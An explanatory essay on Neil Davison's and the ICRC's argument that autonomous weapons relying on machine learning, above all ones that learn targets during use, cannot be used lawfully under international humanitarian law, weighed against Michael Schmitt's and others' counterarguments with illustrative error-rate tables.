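# Neil Davison's argument that unpredictable machine-learning weapons are unlawful

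## Who is Neil Davison, and what does he say about weapons that learn?

Neil Davison is a scientific and policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation in Geneva that protects and assists victims of armed conflict. The ICRC also promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought. Davison works on weapons in its Legal Division. He argues that anyone who uses an autonomous weapon, which selects and strikes targets without human intervention, must be able to foresee and limit what it will do. Machine learning makes that harder, most clearly when the weapon keeps learning after its user has switched it on.

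Davison trained first as a biologist and has a PhD in Peace Studies, according to the biographical notes in Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. He researched arms control at the University of Bradford from 2002 to 2007, then led policy work on international security at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, until 2011. By June 2020 he had represented the ICRC on weapons and disarmament for nine years, a period that included all the UN talks on autonomous weapons up to then. Governments opened those talks in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN weapons treaty.

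Davison mostly speaks for the ICRC. In interviews he says "we" and gives its position, and his signed articles rely on its documents. The 2020 report is an exception. He wrote it with Vincent Boulanin and Moa Peldán Carlsson of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the international lawyer Netta Goussac, and the four state that its views are their own, not the official views of the ICRC or SIPRI.

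### Autonomous weapons and the rules of attack

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, its sensors scan the surroundings and its software compares the sensor data with a target profile, which is a generalised pattern such as the shape of a military vehicle, a radar signature or the way a person moves. A match sets off the strike. Davison explains in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, written for the ICRC, that the vehicle or the victim therefore triggers the weapon, and that the user does not know exactly who or what it will hit, or where, or when. A drone pilot who picks a target on a screen does know these things.

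The definition includes some old and simple devices, such as landmines, which Davison counts as rudimentary autonomous weapons. It also covers air defences that shoot down incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors find something to attack, such as a military radar. None of these needs artificial intelligence. The ICRC points out that air defences generally run on simple rule-based software, in which programmers have set in advance what the machine does with each input. Davison argued in a signed chapter for the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017) that the broad definition lets governments discuss the whole field without prejudging which weapons are lawful.

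Three rules of IHL bind the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack. Under the rule of distinction they may attack only military objectives, combatants, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if they can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive next to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions obliges them to do everything feasible to check that the target is a military one, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as they can, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that they were wrong about the target or the danger to civilians. (A separate rule bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature.)

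These duties fall on human beings, and Davison insists in his UNODA chapter that nobody can transfer them to a machine or a computer program. Whether an attack meets them also depends on when it happens. A house that enemy soldiers are using may be a lawful target in the morning but not at noon, after the soldiers have left. Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when the user activates it, because from then on anything in its area of operation that fits the target profile is in direct danger. Other lawyers hold that the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. If the first view is right, the user has to judge distinction and proportionality before anyone knows what the target is.

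### Training a system, and letting it learn in use

Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with examples. To build software that recognises military vehicles, engineers might feed a program many thousands of labelled pictures. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels, and the result is a model of the task. As Davison puts it, the software in a way writes itself. Nobody wrote the rule it uses to tell a tank from a lorry, and often nobody can find that rule by inspecting the finished model. Such a system is a black box, meaning that people find it extremely hard to predict, explain or test how it gets from an input to an output.

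Many systems stop learning before use. Engineers freeze the model, so soldiers use the same software that testers examined. Other systems keep learning during use, which Davison says developers call "active", "on-line" or "self-learning". Their models keep changing in response to what their sensors detect. A weapon that learned to identify targets this way could, in its third week of use, strike something it would have ignored in every test.

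### The argument in his own order

Davison explained his reasoning at length in March 2021, when Byrne interviewed him for a podcast by the disarmament organisation SafeGround (*Limits on Autonomous Weapons*, Byrne 2021). He started with autonomous weapons as a whole rather than with AI. He said the consequences of using them are "always unpredictable to a degree" because the user neither chooses nor knows the specific target, and he meant this to hold even when nothing malfunctions. A person using an ordinary weapon decides to attack one target at one time and place, whereas a person using an autonomous weapon makes a more general decision and the weapon then triggers itself. Davison said this person would find it very difficult to judge proportionality or take precautions, though he did not say it was impossible.

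This is unpredictability in use, which arises between switching the weapon on and the strike. It would remain even if the user understood every line of the code. A rule-based system responds to the same input in the same way every time, but its effects still depend on who happens to be next to the target.

On Davison's account, militaries already use unpredictable weapons, but in ways that keep the unpredictability from putting civilians at risk. He told Byrne that today's air defences do a very narrow job in autonomous mode. They fire only at objects, and their operators take measures to keep civilians and civilian aircraft out of the area while that mode is on. In his explainer, he adds that humans supervise the weapons closely and can switch them off if something unexpected happens.

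In their 2020 report, Boulanin and colleagues describe this practice in detail, sorting the constraints into controls on the weapon itself (what it may attack, over what area and for how long), controls on the environment, and controls through human supervision. Crews of vehicles with "active protection", which shoots down incoming anti-tank rockets, can turn the system off when the surroundings make it dangerous. Robotic sentry guns find and track a target, but a person decides whether to fire. At sea and in the air, forces use radio and radar to warn civilian traffic away.

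Davison and his co-authors also tried the scheme on fictional but realistic cases at a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. Participants considered imaginary weapons on land, at sea and in the air, varying factors such as the presence of civilians, the target profile and the reliance on machine learning. No single mix of controls suited every case, though most foreseeable situations seemed to need all three kinds. For the mix to be good enough, Davison and his co-authors say, the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where it will operate.

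The same report has evidence that these constraints can fail even without machine learning. Armies put up fences and warning signs around minefields, but civilians kept dying, and in 1997 governments banned anti-personnel mines. Supervision also has a poor record, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in two friendly-fire incidents. Their commander later asked how anyone could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

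Davison told Byrne that machine learning can compound the problem at the level of design if it produces software that users do not properly understand, "or that even changes its functioning over time". In his explainer he calls this unpredictability by design. The officer in charge of a rule-based missile defence does not know which missile will arrive, or when, but does know how the system will respond. If the software is a black box, the officer may not know how it will respond either.

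Davison does not spell out why the existing constraints fail to remove this second kind of uncertainty, but the reason is that two of them depend on anticipating what the software will do. An instruction to attack only tanks limits a weapon only as far as the user knows what the software will identify as a tank. Supervisors can step in only if they can tell that the machine is about to go wrong, and Boulanin and colleagues warn that complex systems, especially learning ones, make effective supervision harder still. Keeping civilians out of the area where the weapon operates protects them whatever the software does, provided the weapon stays inside that area. The argument is therefore weaker for a learning weapon that hunts warships in an empty stretch of ocean, although wounded or surrendering sailors would still be at risk.

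Davison predicts that a growing range of mobile systems, perhaps using AI and perhaps aimed at people, will be used in cities and towns, where most wars are now fought and nobody can count on removing all the civilians. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from March 2026, describes a shift already under way. Forces have generally used autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships where civilians are absent, but the ICRC sees recent trends towards loosening the limits on where, and against what, they may be used.

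In the explainer, which came after the ICRC had recommended new treaty rules in 2021, Davison turns his argument into a proposal that governments prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. He writes that this includes weapons that "learn" targets during use, "and perhaps machine learning-controlled autonomous weapons in general". He is definite about the first group, but leaves open what should happen to a weapon whose engineers trained its model and then froze it. Before recommending the new rule, he asks how the user of a weapon that learns could be reasonably certain that an attack would stay within the law, but he does not state in the explainer that IHL already outlaws either group.

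### The record since 2017

Davison had set out the core of this argument by November 2017, in a chapter for UNODA published under his name, which he notes draws on earlier ICRC papers. He defined predictability as knowledge of how a weapon will function in any given circumstances of use and what effects will result. He distinguished this from reliability, which is how consistently the machine works as intended. He then compared two weapons. The first is a missile defence system that stays in one place, does a single task in a simple environment and has a supervisor who can intervene at any time. A lawyer might well find it predictable enough. The second searches a wide area unsupervised and adapts its functioning to different targets, so the conclusion "may be very different". Davison wrote that software that sets its own goals, or that learns and adapts, "would arguably be inherently unpredictable".

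The chapter also gives commanders a stronger warning than anything in the later interview. A commander who knowingly activates an autonomous weapon without being able to reasonably predict its effects may be criminally responsible for serious violations that follow, to the extent that the decision was reckless.

In an April 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapon systems: An ethical basis for human control?*, Davison wrote that complex algorithms, and especially machine learning, "add a deeper layer of unpredictability". His objection there is mainly moral. What the person activating the weapon intends must be closely enough connected to what the attack does, and unpredictable software weakens that connection. This objection could hold even if the weapon broke no rule of IHL. The post followed an ICRC meeting of independent experts in August 2017, and the ICRC's own report, *Ethics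 and autonomous weapon systems*, also refers to "inherent unpredictability".

Boulanin and colleagues, including Davison, use the phrase "unpredictable by design" in two senses in their June 2020 report. In the legal chapter, it describes weapons that rely on machine learning to adapt how they select and attack targets after activation. In the ethics chapter, it describes any AI control software whose workings people can neither predict nor explain, whether or not it is still learning. Davison's later "perhaps" concerns weapons that fit the second sense but not the first.

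Others at the ICRC make the same argument. Emily Defina, a legal adviser in the ICRC's Pacific delegation, wrote *Operationalising human control* for Grounded Curiosity. The article uses the phrase "unpredictable by design" and presents the three kinds of control. Davison has also written for Just Security, an online forum on law and security.

His account of the problem has hardly changed in these years, but the proposed remedy has. In 2017 he asked states to begin working out where the limits on autonomy should lie. The 2020 report left open whether those limits should be binding rules, voluntary standards or best practice. In March 2021 he told Byrne that the ICRC had been calling for internationally agreed limits for about five years. He then listed the three kinds of control from the report, but did not yet mention a ban on weapons that learn.

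## Why would unpredictability make a weapon unlawful?

Davison outlines a legal argument but skips some of the steps. The ICRC fills them in with its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, which has no named author. The ICRC (2026) still relied on it in an August 2026 working paper for the UN talks. In his explainer, Davison proposes that governments ban weapons whose effects people cannot foresee. The ICRC goes further in its position paper, arguing that existing law already forbids anyone to use them.

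The ICRC makes its case across several chapters. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. People must judge whether an attack is lawful, and cannot leave that judgement to a machine.
2. The user of an autonomous weapon has to make the judgement before switching it on, because afterwards it strikes without further human intervention.
3. The judgement must therefore cover every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active.
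4. To judge those strikes, the user must be able to foresee the weapon's effects with reasonable certainty.
5. A user who cannot foresee the effects can neither direct the weapon at a specific military objective nor limit its effects as IHL requires.
6. IHL prohibits an attack if the attacker cannot direct the weapon or limit its effects, and prohibits the weapon altogether if nobody can.

Conclusion: it is unlawful to use an autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

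### From human judgement to blind firing

The premise that people must make the judgements has wide support. Governments in the UN talks affirmed in 2019 that human judgement is essential for the use of these weapons to comply with international law. The main treaty on the subject, Additional Protocol I of 1977, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take several precautions. A commander would still have to take them even if a manufacturer promised that its machine recognises targets better than soldiers do.

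The ICRC sides with Boulanin and colleagues in the dispute over when an attack begins. It treats each time the weapon selects and strikes something as a separate attack that begins at activation. It cites the CCW's amended protocol on mines, under which several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine. But the argument does not depend on this view. Even if an attack begins only when the weapon picks its target, no person is deciding anything at that moment, so any human judgment about the strike must be made beforehand. A supervisor may get a second chance to stop the strike, though some weapons act too fast for that.

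The requirement that the user judge every possible strike in advance is much harder to meet. In the ICRC's example, a civilian vehicle that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way. Someone who sends a weapon to hunt for such vehicles would therefore have to know how each one will be used for as long as the weapon is active. The user must also weigh civilian harm against military advantage for each strike, unless the strikes serve one larger objective, such as destroying an air-defence system by attacking its radars. The ICRC concludes that users can do all this only by restricting the targets, area and time so that few outcomes are possible.

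In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former US State Department lawyer, argues that the law requires reasonable, good-faith judgements rather than certainty. Someone who fires a long-range missile does not know exactly who will be near the target when it lands either. The ICRC writes that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, but elsewhere it asks only for a reasonable degree of certainty about the effects. If the stricter phrase meant a guarantee, it would rule out nearly every weapon, since any of them can malfunction. The argument is more plausible with the softer standard, which Davison uses.

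To foresee a weapon's effects, the user needs some knowledge of how it works. The ICRC makes a comparison with guided bombs, which are not autonomous weapons. A commander has to know whether a bomb steers by satellite signals or by laser, because an enemy can interfere with satellite signals or block a laser with smoke. The user of an autonomous weapon needs to know what its sensors measure, what the target profile contains, and how darkness, weather or enemy deception could affect them.

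Without that knowledge, the ICRC says, using the weapon amounts to "blind firing". A soldier who shoots over a wall without looking may happen to hit only enemy soldiers, but has not aimed at them. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, an article in a journal of military ethics, similarly argues that it is difficult to see how anyone could adequately direct a significantly unreliable or unpredictable weapon at a specific target.

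### Indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks

IHL has one rule about indiscriminate weapons and another about indiscriminate attacks, and the ICRC uses both. The rule on weapons is Rule 71 in the ICRC's study of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states through their general practice. It prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that they cannot be directed at a specific military objective or that their effects cannot be limited as IHL requires.

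Under Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, an attack is indiscriminate if it is of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction because the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. When states adopted the article, 77 voted for it, France voted against and 16 abstained. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, part of the customary law study, nevertheless records no official practice to the contrary. The definition therefore also binds states outside the treaty, including the United States.

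(One footnote in the position paper gives the treaty source for this rule as Article 54(1). That is a mistake, because Article 54(1) prohibits starving civilians as a method of warfare. A later footnote correctly cites Article 51(4).)

The two rules have very different consequences. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, explained the difference in an article subtitled *A Reply to the Critics* (2013), written against a call by Human Rights Watch to ban fully autonomous weapons. Biological weapons are unlawful in themselves, even against enemy troops. A rifle is a lawful weapon, although a soldier can use it unlawfully by shooting a civilian. No army may use a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature anywhere, but if only the attack is indiscriminate, the same weapon may be lawful elsewhere. However, the ICRC (2020) calls the ban on indiscriminate attacks absolute and not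 subject to feasibility, so a commander cannot justify such an attack by saying that nothing better was available.

In the position paper, the ICRC first argues that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if opaque software prevents people from understanding, predicting or explaining what it will do, because they cannot then direct it. The ICRC adds that this concern is greater if the weapon learns after an attack has begun. It then discusses swarms, whose behaviour people can describe only in probabilities, and concludes that such weapons based on machine learning would "likely" be indiscriminate by nature. In the executive summary, it says only that these features "potentially" make a weapon indiscriminate.

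The ICRC is firmer about attacks. It argues that a commander who uses a weapon without being able to sufficiently foresee its effects in the circumstances carries out an indiscriminate attack, even if the weapon itself is lawful. That would include switching on a weapon meant for troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or without knowing what else in the area could trigger it.

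A learning weapon fits some parts of the definition better than others. In its customary law study, the ICRC concedes that the part about limiting effects "begs the question" of what the limits are. States have mostly had in mind weapons whose effects cannot be controlled in time and space, and the standard example is a disease that spreads from soldiers to civilians. A learning weapon's blast stays where it lands, and only its choice of target may be unpredictable. It is therefore easier to argue that nobody can direct the weapon than that nobody can limit its effects, and the study also derives Rule 71 from the part about directing the weapon.

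### A constructed example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what changes when a weapon learns during use. Suppose a commander sends a weapon over an area with 10 military and 200 civilian vehicles. It recognises 95% of the military vehicles and mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for military vehicles. If its sensors examine each vehicle once, it will on average strike 9.5 military vehicles and 4 civilian ones. About 30% of the vehicles it strikes are civilian, even though it misidentifies only 2% of civilian vehicles, because civilian vehicles far outnumber military ones.

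If the weapon keeps learning and its error rate for civilian vehicles rises to 10%, it will strike 20 of them on average, and the civilian share will rise to about 68%. The table also includes a case in which the commander first closes the roads, leaving only 5 civilian vehicles in the area.

| Civilian vehicles in the area | Error rate | Military vehicles struck | Civilian vehicles struck | Civilian share |
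|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 9.5 | 4 | 30% |
| 200 | 10% | 9.5 | 20 | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 9.5 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 5 | 10% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |

With 200 civilian vehicles present, the ICRC would call the attack indiscriminate even at 2%, since the commander could expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. Learning would make that unlawful attack worse. With the roads closed, learning could change whether the attack is lawful. The commander expects one mistaken strike in every ten such operations and might reasonably judge that acceptable. After the weapon has changed, the figure is one in every two. The commander's judgement no longer holds, because it was about the weapon before it changed, but nobody has made a new decision.

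The risk to civilians also grows the longer a weapon runs, even if it does not learn. If each of the 200 civilian vehicles passes the sensors ten times, with a separate 2% risk of triggering a strike each time, about 37 of them will trigger one, compared with about 4 if each passes only once.

Trumbull gives a similar example of a loitering weapon that correctly identifies 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle. He argues that a commander can still use it lawfully by sending it out at night, when the buses are empty, and programming it to stay 500 feet away from schools. A smaller warhead would reduce the harm to any civilians near the real targets. These precautions work because testing has shown which mistake the weapon makes. If it kept learning, it might start mistaking ambulances for armoured vehicles, and ambulances carry people at night.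 Trumbull says that learning after activation adds further uncertainty, but does not say whether his precautions would still be enough.

### Legal review of software that changes

Before adopting a new weapon, states party to Additional Protocol I must determine under Article 36 whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Schmitt holds that customary law also requires states outside the treaty to review new weapons before using them. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They generally leave proportionality and precautions to the commander, because both depend on the particular attack.

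For the weapon in the example, reviewers could establish that the software misidentified 2% of civilian vehicles in tests. They could then approve the weapon for use only in areas that civilians have left. But their finding applies only to the version of the software they tested. The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. Schmitt, who disagrees with much of the case against autonomous weapons, also says any significant modification requires a review. He cites a 2011 US Air Force instruction that covers any "contemplated modification" of an existing weapon.

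That instruction assumes that someone plans the change and can show it to a lawyer first. A weapon that learns during use may change between one strike and the next, when no lawyer is there to review it. The state could freeze the software, retrain it at base and review the new version before sending it out again, but then the weapon would no longer be learning during use. To approve a weapon that does, reviewers would have to assess the learning process and establish a firm limit on how far it could change the weapon's behaviour. If they could show that the error rate in the example would never exceed 10%, the commander could plan for 10% from the start. If they could not establish such a limit, they would be approving the weapon without knowing how it might later behave.

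The reviewers would also need engineers who can explain the system. At a May 2025 symposium on the law of future warfare, many of the scientists and technologists acknowledged that they do not yet fully understand how future autonomous weapons will reach lethal decisions, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS*.

### Is such a weapon indiscriminate by nature?

The claim that unpredictability makes the weapon itself unlawful is the easiest part of the argument to attack. The ICRC requires that people be able to use an autonomous weapon lawfully in "all of the normal or expected circumstances", so a weapon fails if nobody could use it lawfully in even one of them. Schmitt's test is much easier to pass. He considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature only if, given its intended use, nobody could use it discriminately under any circumstances.

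Schmitt illustrates this with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. They were too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city reliably, so firing them at cities, as Iraq repeatedly did, was unlawful. But an army could have used them lawfully against troops in open desert, so Schmitt counts them as lawful weapons. They would fail the ICRC's test if firing at cities was one of their expected uses.

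He applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. Even one that cannot tell a tank from a bus can be lawful in itself, because an army could send it against tanks in a remote desert, or a navy could launch it from warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. Nathan Wood similarly argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that the rule of distinction is mainly about how people use weapons, and that it cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future autonomous weapons. But he accepts that IHL forbids weapons that nobody can use discriminately.

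The treaty gives Schmitt some support. Article 36 requires states to determine whether the use of a weapon would be unlawful in "some or all" circumstances, so its drafters expected some weapons to be unlawful only in certain situations. Article 51(4) covers attacks of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction, and it is hard to see how an attack in an empty desert could do that. The ICRC's premises also support him. They require the user to judge every possible strike, and the user can do so without knowing which target the weapon will choose if everything within its reach is a lawful target. The ICRC's statement that nobody can lawfully use a weapon they cannot understand, predict or explain is broader than those premises justify.

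The ICRC replies that an opaque weapon differs from an inaccurate one. Iraqi officers could know roughly how far a Scud would stray and pick a target with enough empty ground around it. But the ICRC argues that nobody can direct a weapon at all without being able to tell what it will treat as a target. Soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender are also protected even where there are no civilians, which matters most for weapons that target people.

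This reply is weaker if a fixed mechanism, such as a limited fuel supply, keeps the weapon inside an area that contains only lawful targets. Schmitt makes such confinement a condition of his own argument. If a weapon cannot tell civilians from combatants, its users must at least be able to confine it to places without civilians, through its range, its programming or a time limit.

He also wrote in 2013 that autonomous weapons, as militaries then envisaged them, would attack only targets that met "predetermined criteria". Learning during use can change those criteria, so his confidence that very few autonomous weapons would be unlawful by nature does not necessarily extend to weapons that learn.

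The two readings are closest on weapons meant for cities. Schmitt says that an autonomous weapon designed to attack people in urban areas is indiscriminate by nature if it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. If learning during use made that ability unreliable, he and the ICRC should both reject the weapon outright.

The ICRC's and Schmitt's readings differ on a learning weapon meant only for places without civilians. On the ICRC's reading, it is probably still unlawful in itself. On Schmitt's, it is lawful as long as its users can keep it in such places, but an operator who released it among civilians, knowing that it could not tell them from combatants, would commit a war crime. On either reading, a commander may not use a weapon among civilians without being able to foresee what it will strike, but only the ICRC's reading turns that rule into a ban on the weapon wherever anyone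 uses it.

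## How unpredictable is too unpredictable, and is all machine learning covered?

Neither the ICRC nor Schmitt gives a number for how well a commander must be able to foresee what a weapon will strike. This standard matters most for weapons whose software is trained and then frozen, which Davison would only "perhaps" ban.

### Why trained software is hard to predict

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, one of two technical papers the ICRC published on the subject in 2019, warns that because a machine-learning system builds its own rules, its developers find it hard to tell when training is complete or even what the system has learned. For example, if most of the tank photographs in a training set show muddy ground, the system may learn to respond to the mud, and testers who use photographs from the same set will not notice.

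The ICRC adds that a machine-learning system may respond differently when the same situation recurs. A frozen network does normally give the same output for identical input, but no sensor records a scene identically twice. Dust or a lower sun changes thousands of pixel values, and engineers cannot list in advance which of those changes will make the network classify a lorry as a tank.

War makes the problem worse because good training data are scarce. An army can photograph its own vehicles in every season, but it will have fewer pictures of the enemy's and perhaps none of a farm truck piled with a family's furniture. The ICRC also points out that image-recognition software has no concept of the things it labels, so it can make mistakes that no human would. A supervisor therefore cannot predict these mistakes by asking what would confuse a person.

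Enemies will also try to cause mistakes. The ICRC cites 2018 work in which researchers designed 3D-printed objects to fool an image classifier, which labelled a turtle as a rifle and a baseball as an espresso. This shows that such failures can happen, but not how often a current targeting system would fail in the field.

Several systems together can behave in ways that nobody saw when testing each one alone. The ICRC warns in its position paper of "emergent behaviours" in swarms and of unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's. For example, if each drone in a swarm partly follows its neighbours, one drone's mistaken turn towards a convoy could lead the others to turn towards it too.

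Interpretability research, the study of what the parts of a trained network do, may eventually weaken the premise that machine-learning systems are black boxes. Researchers have worked out what some neurons in open language models respond to. But those models are not targeting systems, and knowing what a neuron responds to is far from enough to predict what a weapon will strike.

The other technical paper, the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), draws on a meeting with independent experts in June 2018. It distinguishes predictability in the narrow sense, which is knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, from predictability in the broad sense, which is knowing the outcome. A person can have either without the other. A soldier who lays a pressure mine knows how it works but not who will step on it. A naval officer who releases a black-box weapon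 into a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships doesn't know how it chooses among them, but knows that it will hit an enemy warship or nothing. IHL is mainly concerned with the outcome. Much of the disagreement about machine learning is over how far a user can know the outcome without knowing the process.

### Frozen, retested and still learning

Freezing a model stops it from changing after the tests but leaves every other source of uncertainty in place. The ICRC's recommendations to governments (ICRC, 2021) cover frozen models at least in part. In them, the ICRC argues that a weapon's functioning could be opaque because it relies on machine learning or because it changes during use, so a weapon can be too opaque even if it doesn't change during use. The ICRC also argues that, whatever the environment, machine learning makes it extremely difficult for people to understand a weapon's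 process "and, therefore, to predict and explain" it.

That "therefore" is open to challenge, because people can often predict what they cannot explain if they have watched it enough times. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Testers can study a frozen model in the same way, because it doesn't change while they study it. But their results hold only where the battlefield resembles the tests. If a frozen model only has to recognise the radar signal of one type of air-defence battery, testers can cover most of the conditions it will meet. One that picks out fighters in a town faces an almost unlimited variety of people and behaviour, so the ICRC's argument is nearly as strong for it as for a weapon that learns.

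An army might instead update the model between missions and retest it. Each version is then a frozen model, so the same reasoning applies. But retraining a network on new examples can make it worse at handling old ones, so engineers have to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones. Armies will also most want an update just after the enemy has changed its vehicles or tactics, when they have the fewest examples to test with.

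Davison's argument is strongest against a weapon that changes its targeting during an attack, because tests of the earlier version no longer show how the weapon in use will behave. Such a weapon may also learn the wrong things. People label the pictures used in training, but nobody in the field tells the software whether the vehicle it has just destroyed was military, so it may treat its mistakes as correct answers and repeat them. An enemy could exploit this by feeding it misleading examples.

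Davison is concerned with weapons that learn new targets, not with all machine learning. A drone whose software adapts to crosswinds, for example, changes how it flies but not what it attacks. His argument would also be weaker for a weapon that could only learn to hold fire more often, provided engineers could guarantee that it never added a target.

### What would each wording ban?

In 2021, the ICRC recommended that governments prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used" such that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. It has since worded this recommendation in several ways, and the different versions would not all ban the same weapons.

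"Sufficiently" has no numerical threshold, and a single one would make little sense, because how predictable a weapon must be depends on how many civilians are nearby. In the earlier example, with the roads closed and 5 civilian vehicles left in the area, an error rate of 2% led to one mistaken strike in every ten operations. With 200 civilian vehicles present, the error rate would have to be 0.05% to give the same result.

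The amount of testing needed also depends on what error rate is acceptable. If testers show a weapon 300 civilian vehicles and it misidentifies none, its true error rate could still be 1%, since a weapon with that rate would pass the test about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate above 0.05% with the same confidence, they would need to show it about 6,000 vehicles without an error, and those vehicles would have to resemble the ones in the area of the attack.

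In its position paper, the ICRC says people must understand a weapon's effects well enough for the user to be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate. IHL already relies on terms that require judgment, such as "excessive" in the rule of proportionality. But each government would judge its own weapons, and one that wanted to keep a weapon could call almost any tested system sufficiently predictable. When it proposed the ban in 2021, the ICRC said it looked forward to working out with governments exactly what the ban would cover.

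The 2021 recommendation and the main chapters of the position paper use the phrase "understood, predicted and explained", but the executive summary that the ICRC later added uses "understood, predicted or explained". Read strictly, the version with "or" is narrower, although it sounds broader. It covers only weapons whose effects people can neither understand nor predict nor explain, while the version with "and" also covers weapons whose effects they can, for example, understand and predict but not explain. Ordinary readers may take either phrase either way, so a treaty would need to state whether failing one of the three is enough.

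The users of a weapon with a frozen model and well-established error rates can predict its behavior statistically, but may be unable to explain why it struck a particular vehicle. Such a weapon is lawful under the proposed treaty if a weapon must fail all three to be prohibited, but if failing one is enough, it is unlawful, as are most weapons that rely on deep neural networks. The ICRC insists on explanation because investigators need to know why a weapon struck someone before they can hold anyone to account for a violation.

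"Designed or used" covers more than "designed" alone. A ban on weapons designed to be unpredictable in this sense applies to a type of weapon wherever it is used, even if its designers did not intend it to be unpredictable. Adding "or used" extends the ban to an otherwise predictable weapon in a place where its user cannot foresee what will trigger it. The ICRC's position paper recommends a ban based on design in its chapter on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, and a ban based on use in its chapter on attacks. Its final proposal combines them, covering weapons that are unpredictable "due to their design or the circumstances and manner of use".

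The table applies three of the possible wordings to four imaginary weapons. It takes "explain" to include explaining how the software reached its decision.

| Weapon | "Designed", and people lack any one of the three | "Designed", and people lack all three | "Designed or used", and people lack any one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence with written rules, in a closed military area | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
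| Weapon with written rules, built for open country but released over a town | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Frozen model with known error rates but unexplained decisions | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Model that learns new targets without limit during an attack | Banned | Banned | Banned |

"Allowed" here means only that the new ban would not apply. Releasing the second weapon over a town could still be an indiscriminate attack under existing law.

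The ICRC has also changed what people must be able to understand about a weapon. In 2021 it referred only to the weapon's effects. The final proposal of its later position paper refers to "functioning and effects". The officer with the black-box weapon in the empty sea could satisfy the 2021 version, since the effects are clear enough, but the later version would ban that weapon because nobody can explain how it functions. The ICRC also lists machine-learning weapons as an example of weapons "likely" to have unpredictable effects, and makes no exception for frozen models. This goes further than Davison's "perhaps", though "likely" still allows a government to show that a particular weapon is an exception.

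### Are known error rates enough?

Armies already use weapons whose effects they can predict only as probabilities. Engineers rate an unguided bomb by the radius of the circle within which half of such bombs land, and planners can use that figure to decide how close to a hospital they may drop one. If tests show that a targeting model misidentifies 2% of civilian vehicles, a commander would seem to have the same kind of knowledge.

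The ICRC writes that people can predict a complex swarm's performance only through "probability distributions tied to anticipated environmental inputs", and finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. If this is an objection to probabilities in general, it would also rule out the bomb and conflict with the ICRC's own standard, which requires only a reasonable degree of certainty and expects users to allow for some risk of error.

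The objection is stronger if the emphasis falls on "anticipated". A bomb's spread depends on factors that crews can measure, such as height, speed and wind, whereas a recognition model's error rate depends on which vehicles happen to drive past. Two weapons might each misidentify 20 of the 1,000 civilian vehicles in a test, an error rate of 2%. One makes its mistakes at random, while the other misidentifies every water tanker and nothing else, and the test happened to include 20 tankers. In a town with 200 civilian vehicles, 30 of them water tankers, the first weapon would strike about 4 civilian vehicles and the second would strike all 30 tankers.

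A commander who knew about the tankers could plan around them, as Trumbull's commander does with school buses, but one who knew only the 2% figure would be badly misled. Error rates can therefore be enough when testers also know what kinds of mistakes the system makes and the area of the attack resembles the test conditions. With a black box, testers can find such patterns only by trying many different cases, and they may not think to include water tankers.

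### Soldiers, machines and civilian lives

Soldiers are unpredictable too. They panic, misjudge distances and sometimes commit crimes, and nobody can determine their reasons by examining their brains. Davison answers that a machine's calculation is not a human judgement and that the machine has no legal duties. A soldier ordered to attack must still apply the law, and a court can punish one who does not. The ICRC similarly writes that using machine learning for such tasks is "not replacing like with like".

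This explains why the law treats an unpredictable soldier differently from an unpredictable weapon, but it does not show that civilians are safer with the soldier. Davison's answer also leaves out a difference that affects civilians' safety. Soldiers tend to make different mistakes from one another, whereas a thousand weapons running the same frozen model will all make the same mistake, and may keep making it until someone notices and withdraws them.

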